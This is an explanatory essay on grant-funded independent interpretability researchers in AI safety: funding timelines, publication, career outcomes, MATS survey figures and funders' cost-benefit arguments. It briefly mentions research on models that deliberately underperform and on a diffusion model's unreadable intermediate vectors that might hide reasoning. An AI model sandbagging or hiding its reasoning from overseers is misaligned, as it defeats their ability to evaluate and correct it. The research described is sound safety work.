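Researchers accepted these conditions partly because they could start quickly. In 2021, Wentworth usually heard back from the LTFF about a month after applying. Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's managers, wanted applicants to explain their plans as they would in an email to him. The fund became much slower in 2023, when it was short of money. Fellowships with fixed start dates take longer even when they run on time. OpenAI closed applications for its fellowship on 3 May 2026, promised answers by 25 July and set the start for 14 September. Applicants for MATS's winter 2027 round also had to wait more than four months between the deadline and the first day.

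Independent researchers also decide for themselves when to publish. Wentworth puts most of his work straight onto LessWrong. Bloom released a set of autoencoders with an informal post, and other people were testing them the next day.

Open publication is less unusual than it was, because many fellows at AI companies now publish too. Anthropic reports that more than 200 people have taken part in its fellowship since early 2025 and that over 65% have published work from it. But OpenAI expects each fellow to produce a substantial output such as a paper or dataset, and Anthropic has a similar aim. Independent researchers can more easily post a small or failed experiment, as Logan Smith did in 2023, because they do not have to turn it into a paper.

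The freedom to change topic was probably the most valuable benefit. Bloom moved to sparse autoencoders partway through a grant for other work, after his funders agreed. Chan had planned to study adversarial training, which makes models robust by training them on inputs designed to fool them. While he was working, other researchers took up many of his planned questions, so he turned to the theory of interpretability.

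In one project, Chan and his collaborators asked whether the length and quality of a mathematical proof could measure how well someone understands a network. They proved useful guarantees about very small transformers that pick out the largest number in a list, but Chan did not expect such proofs to work for the most advanced models. His other project was about superposition. Anthropic's toy models had mostly shown how a network could store overlapping features in one layer, while Chan's group modelled how it could compute with them over many layers. Chan later doubted the assumptions behind that model because they did not allow one feature to suppress another. Both projects depended more on mathematics than on expensive hardware, which suited Chan because he was using borrowed computing.

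Researchers who were free to choose their own topics still tended to choose similar ones. As a grantmaker, Chan had found that most people in AI safety worked on some form of mechanistic interpretability or on testing language models for dangerous behaviour. They may have believed these were the best topics, but newcomers also need references, advice and the next grant, which are easier to get in a field that senior people already follow. Chan wanted to open up a new area of research and had better contacts than most, but he still ended up in interpretability, although on theoretical questions that he considered much more neglected than sparse autoencoders.

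## Careers after the grant and funders' verdicts

Most of the best-known grant-funded interpretability researchers now work for organizations. Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda work at Google DeepMind, Hoagy Cunningham went to Anthropic, and Joseph Bloom leads a team at the UK AI Security Institute. Funders point to careers like these as evidence that small grants to individuals are effective. However, successful researchers are the easiest to trace, and nobody has published what became of most of the others.

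### Where the best-known grantees went

Author lists help date some of the moves. Cunningham received a first LTFF grant in October 2022 and was an Anthropic author by May 2024, when Templeton and colleagues published their study of Claude 3 Sonnet. Two more of the study's 26 authors, Adam Jermyn and Monte MacDiarmid, had also done grant-funded research. Cunningham had far greater resources at Anthropic, where the largest dictionary had 33.6 million entries, compared with 1,024 in the main Pythia-70M dictionaries.

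Bilal Chughtai, who had two LTFF grants in 2023, was at Apollo Research by January 2025, according to the affiliations in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). By June 2026 Chughtai had moved to Google DeepMind and was one of three primary contributors to *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026), which Conmy and Nanda also co-wrote. Nanda had supervised both Conmy and Chughtai on LTFF grants, so both met a future colleague through their grants.

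The paper is about a model that repeatedly revises a whole block of text instead of writing one token at a time. Between revisions, it passes forward vectors that people can't read directly and that might hide some of its reasoning. Engels and colleagues found they could limit these vectors to the eight most likely tokens at each position without hurting the model's benchmark results.

Bloom co-founded Decode Research before joining the UK AI Security Institute, where he is Head of Model Transparency, according to MATS's *Joseph Bloom*. His team has studied how to catch models that deliberately perform below their ability. Jay Bailey, whom the LTFF paid to work on Bloom's decision transformer project, also worked at the institute and is now at Arcadia Impact, according to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*.

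Jessica Rumbelow founded a company, Leap Laboratories, planning to automate interpretability methods and sell the results to pay for long-term research. AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *Jessica Rumbelow* lists $195,000 in seed funding from April 2023, more than two and a half times the largest stipend in the LTFF interpretability tally. The entry lists the company's launch as the outcome but includes nothing about its discoveries or earnings.

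One of the smallest grants led to a useful paper. In June 2023 the LTFF gave Bart Bussmann $9,057 to spend two months testing whether technical alignment research was a good fit. Bussmann later joined MATS and became first author of a paper on Matryoshka autoencoders. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues train several nested dictionaries at once, and each smaller one must reconstruct the activations without help from the larger ones. This discourages feature absorption. In the earlier example, "short" had the activation G + H, where G stood for "starts with S". If a small dictionary contains only G, the squared error is 1 when G is active and 2 when it is not, so training favors keeping the general feature active.

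### Counting the 2023–24 grantees

The LTFF tally contains 19 named people with interpretability grants. Author lists, profiles and project records give a later outcome for six of them.

| Latest known outcome | Number | People |
|---|---|---|
| Joined a company or research organisation | 2 | Cunningham, Chughtai |
| Independent, or no employer listed | 2 | Logan Smith, Yuxiao Li |
| Published since, employer unknown | 1 | Aidan Ewart |
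| Maintained software on grants, then stepped back | 1 | Bryce Meyer |
| Unknown | 13 | |

The 13 unknown cases are not evidence of failure, because the count comes from a small set of public pages and not from a search for every grantee. Several of the 13 have probably published papers or found jobs. One, Sviatoslav Chalnev, received a second LTFF grant in April 2024, which shows only that Chalnev's independent work was due to continue for another six months. Another has the same name as a Google DeepMind author, but the name alone is not enough to confirm that they are the same person.

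At least four of the six have published since their grants. Smith co-wrote *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues), which used board-game models to test autoencoders. Ewart and Chughtai were co-authors of a 2025 paper on testing models by tampering with them, according to ML Anthology's *Chughtai, Bilal*. Ewart also received $23,159 from the LTFF in March 2024 for a MATS extension on a different safety topic.

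Too many employers are unknown to calculate a useful employment rate. The share of the group with a job in the field could be anywhere from 2 in 19 (11%), if none of the people with unknown employers has one, to 17 in 19 (89%), if all of them do. The group also excludes Conmy, whose grant is missing from the LTFF's report, and Bloom, whose first grant came earlier. Adding only these two because they are well known would make the group look more successful.

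### What MATS alumni report

MATS has better figures, although its alumni work on many areas of AI safety besides interpretability. In 2026 it reported that 631 people had taken part since late 2021 and that 75% of alumni were working in AI alignment, transparency and security, but it did not say how many alumni it had data on. MATS had earlier reported about 80% for alumni in general. A later MATS announcement limits that 80% to people who graduated before 2025 and adds that 10% had co-founded active AI safety startups. Some of the difference may be because recent graduates have had less time to find work.

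MATS's 2024 survey was answered by 72 alumni of its first four programmes, or 46% of the total. Of these, 49% were working or interning in AI alignment and 29% were doing alignment research independently. These two groups make up 56 of roughly 157 alumni, so the share of all alumni doing alignment work could be anywhere between 36% and 90%, depending on what those who did not reply were doing.

In the same survey, 68% of respondents had published alignment research during or after MATS, most often as a LessWrong post. MATS reports that for 78%, the publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. That figure includes people who answered only "possibly", and people who enjoyed a programme may give it too much credit.

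A survey of MATS alumni in the third quarter of 2025 drew 123 responses. MATS (2026) warns that mainly engaged and successful alumni responded, and treats the results as an upper limit on the programme's effect. The results by cohort cover 106 people, about 64% of whom had published since MATS. The employment figures are unreliable. The table lists at least 90% of respondents in all but one cohort as working at an AI safety organisation, but it also lists between 50% and 100% as working at a frontier AI company. Either many people were counted under both headings or the responses were miscoded.

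Alumni most often credited MATS with improving their research or technical skills (32 people), followed by a stronger résumé (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21). People could apparently choose more than one answer, but the last three were mentioned 75 times in total, so funded newcomers also gain ways to show employers ability that they may already have had.

### The funders' case

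Funders argue that a few big successes can justify many small grants that achieve little. Suppose a grant costs *c* and has a probability *p* of leading to a success worth *V*. If the success would partly have happened anyway, the grant deserves only a share *a* of its value. The grant is worth making when

p × a × V > c

If a grant of $40,000, the LTFF's median for interpretability, had a 5% chance of success and deserved half the credit, the success would have to be worth more than $1.6 million to justify the grant. These odds are invented, but the example shows why funders can accept a high failure rate and need a plausible estimate of what a success is worth.

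They also argue that individuals notice researchers whom large foundations miss. Manifund expects many people's first $100,000 of grants to do more good than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000, because each person knows only part of the field. Its regrantors gave Bloom $25,000 in 2023, and Neuronpedia received $2,500, its first funding, after its creator posted a proposal. Manifund also helps by handling the paperwork for gifts to individuals. *Why self fund your regranting* explains that many wealthy donors give through charitable accounts that pay only registered charities, so an individual researcher must first find a charity to receive the money.

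The LTFF openly intended some grants to train future staff. Zhang and colleagues list $61,000 to speed up Philip Quirke's move into AI safety and $30,000 for Dillon Bowen to make a similar move. They believed Anthropic had hired some of the independent researchers the fund had paid to study sparse autoencoders, and Cunningham's move is consistent with this.

In its 2026 retrospective, Manifund presents six successes from its regranting programme. Besides Bloom and Neuronpedia, which it treats as one case, they are:

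- Timaeus, a research group that studies how structure forms in networks during training
- Apollo Research
- ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology
- a benchmark of hazardous knowledge
- Rob Long's research on AI consciousness.

Long's case is the clearest example of a small grant changing someone's plans. A regrantor paid $7,200 for Long to spend five weeks on research instead of applying for jobs. A year later Long founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million.

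Manifund chose these cases by asking an AI system, Claude Cowork, to rank all its past regrants, then picking the first five and the eighth. Together they received about $741,000, or 14% of the $5.2 million regranted so far, and only about $35,000 of that $741,000 went to people working alone. The retrospective, which was also an appeal for donations, is therefore better evidence for funding new organisations early than for paying individual researchers.

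### Did one grant repay the whole programme?

Manifund claims that its first regrants to Timaeus alone would more than justify all the money it has regranted. Its regrantors gave Timaeus $143,200 in August 2023, when it was a six-month research project. Timaeus merged into a new organisation, Resolution, in June 2026, and Coefficient Giving awarded Resolution $160 million.

Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) treats the early donors like investors in a startup. Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023, and Manifund credits it with 20% of Resolution's grant. The value of the regrants would then be

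(143,200 / 599,700) × 20% × $160 million ≈ $7.6 million

The multiplication is right, but the result depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Change to Manifund's assumptions | Value of the 2023 regrants |
|---|---|
| None | $7.6 million |
| Count only the guaranteed part of Resolution's grant | $5.16 million |
| Credit Timaeus with 10% instead of 20% | $3.8 million |
| Let each later year's donors take a 20% stake | $3.9 million |

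Of the $160 million grant, $108 million is guaranteed. The other $52 million depends on Resolution's hiring and computing needs, according to its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Counting only the guaranteed money puts the value just below the $5.2 million the claim requires.

The 20% credit is a guess. Manifund considers it conservative because about half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus. But Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes Resolution as led by Geoffrey Irving, and Manifund accepts that Irving may deserve much of the credit. With the full $160 million, the claim fails if Timaeus's share is below about 13.6%.

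The last row of the table corrects for dilution. A startup usually issues new shares when it raises money, which leaves earlier investors with a smaller fraction of the company. Manifund assumes that Timaeus sold the same fraction every year but does not reduce the early donors' stake. If that fraction is *e*, three more years of fundraising multiply their stake by (1 − *e*)³. The stake shrinks by almost half if *e* is 20%, and the claim is false if *e* is above about 12%.

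Even the lowest figure in the table is more than 25 times the original donation, but the figures all measure money raised, not the quality of the research. Resolution has yet to spend most of its grant, and a large grant could still produce disappointing research. Unlike a startup's investors, Manifund has no shares to sell, so it can't turn the $7.6 million into grants for other researchers.

The early money may also have made less difference than the calculation implies. In *What makes a good "regrant"?*, a 2025 review of the same regrants, Jesse Richardson of Manifund concedes that Timaeus would probably have received its later funding anyway, but credits the regrants with letting it start several months sooner and with more security. Jesse Hoogland, who founded Timaeus, agrees that the regrants let it start months sooner, but is "pretty sure" that Manifund's public support also helped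 it win later grants. If Richardson is right, the regrants bought a few months of research, which may still have been a good use of $143,200.

### The case against funding individuals

Critics can object that the examples are selected, since a funder that looks back over hundreds of grants will find a few impressive careers even if the average grant achieved nothing. Funders can reply that they never expected the average grant to do well, and that Manifund links to a full list of its regrants that anyone can check. That reply works only if someone counts the failures and puts a believable value on the successes, and the Timaeus calculation does neither.

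Richardson discussed three regrants, totalling $550,000, that had been a poor fit for the programme. All went to projects at established organisations. One complaint was that a regrantor, Dan Hendrycks, had funded a project at his own organisation. Hendrycks disputed this and suggested that his similar grant for the hazardous-knowledge benchmark would be a fairer test. Manifund later included that benchmark among its six successes. The examples suggest that Manifund is more comfortable with small, early grants than with large ones. But neither review describes a stipend to an individual that produced nothing, and there must have been some.

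A second objection is that funders choose people who would have been hired anyway. Conmy had already contributed to *Interpretability in the Wild*, and Rumbelow had a doctorate and several publications. Employers look for these things too, so a later job is weak evidence that the grant helped. The MATS survey gives this view some support, since 30% of respondents said they would have taken part without any stipend. But the programme lasted only ten weeks, and working unpaid for that long is much easier than doing so for a year.

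The best reply to this objection is that timing and topic matter as well as the final job. Cunningham and Smith published on sparse autoencoders before most companies had shown much interest in them, and had no laboratory job that would have paid for the work. Bloom might also have found it harder to change topic in a job. The objection is therefore stronger against claims about careers than against claims about particular papers or software. Nobody outside the LTFF can test either kind of claim properly without the names of rejected applicants.

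Others object that charities paid to train people whom rich companies then hired. The LTFF's published grants to Cunningham and Chughtai total about $146,000, or roughly $198,000 with Conmy's, which Anthropic and Google DeepMind could easily have afforded. Once hired, a researcher may also stop maintaining public tools or lose the freedom to publish awkward results.

Since some of the grants were for training, a funder can count the hires as successes, provided the researchers still do useful safety work. Chughtai, Conmy and Nanda published their work on DiffusionGemma, and Bloom went to a government institute instead of an AI company. The risk that grant money helps companies build more powerful models seems real but small. Only one respondent to the 2024 MATS survey (1.4%) worked on AI capabilities. MATS separately named three alumni of its early programmes who had put their work in that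 category, two of them on Anthropic's pretraining team. Companies have also begun to pay for more of this training themselves, through fellowships such as Anthropic's.

A commenter on the payout report by Zhang and colleagues, apparently an LTFF staff member, gives a different reason for caution. The commenter often thinks that a job at an existing organisation suits applicants better than independent work or founding something new. The comment answered a question about AI policy, where the commenter saw many excellent organisations. But the commenter counted only a handful of active organisations in technical research, and in 2024 saw this as a reason to fund technical researchers independently.

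That reason is weaker now that Apollo Research has grown from eight people to about 40 and Resolution is hiring theorists and engineers at salaries well above those at most charities. A capable interpretability researcher has more places to apply than in 2023, so the commenter's advice increasingly fits technical applicants too. But applicants still far outnumber places. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 round of MATS, which made around 120 offers. For someone who narrowly misses out, a small grant may be the only way to keep working on the subject full time.

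### A stage for most, a career for a few

Most of the researchers whose careers are documented were independent for less than two years. Cunningham was at Anthropic within 19 months of receiving a first LTFF grant. Chughtai and Conmy both had employers within 18 months of theirs, and Bloom was at Decode Research less than two years after his. These figures are upper limits, because an author list shows only that someone had joined by a certain date.

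The working conditions discourage people from staying longer. One respondent to the 2024 MATS survey had applied for AI safety jobs for years and found short-term grants "too stressful for me now that I've tried it". Another called independent research "incredibly grueling and lonesome". Many of the 29% who were working independently may since have found jobs, but MATS has not published results that follow the same people over time.

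Newcomers in 2026 are more likely to spend this period inside a programme. Most MATS fellows continue into the MATS extension, which brings their total support to between nine and fifteen months. The LTFF, which was the funder most likely to renew a stipend several times, has closed.

A few people have stayed independent for years. Smith's Manifund profile, *Logan Riggs Smith*, lists no employer and describes continuing work on interpretability since the 2023 paper, now with a type of model built from tensor networks that Smith considers easier to interpret. John Wentworth was still living on grants in January 2024, when the LTFF awarded $200,000 for another year of research. That is two and a half times the annual rate of the fund's median interpretability stipend, and Wentworth had spent five years building a reputation by then.
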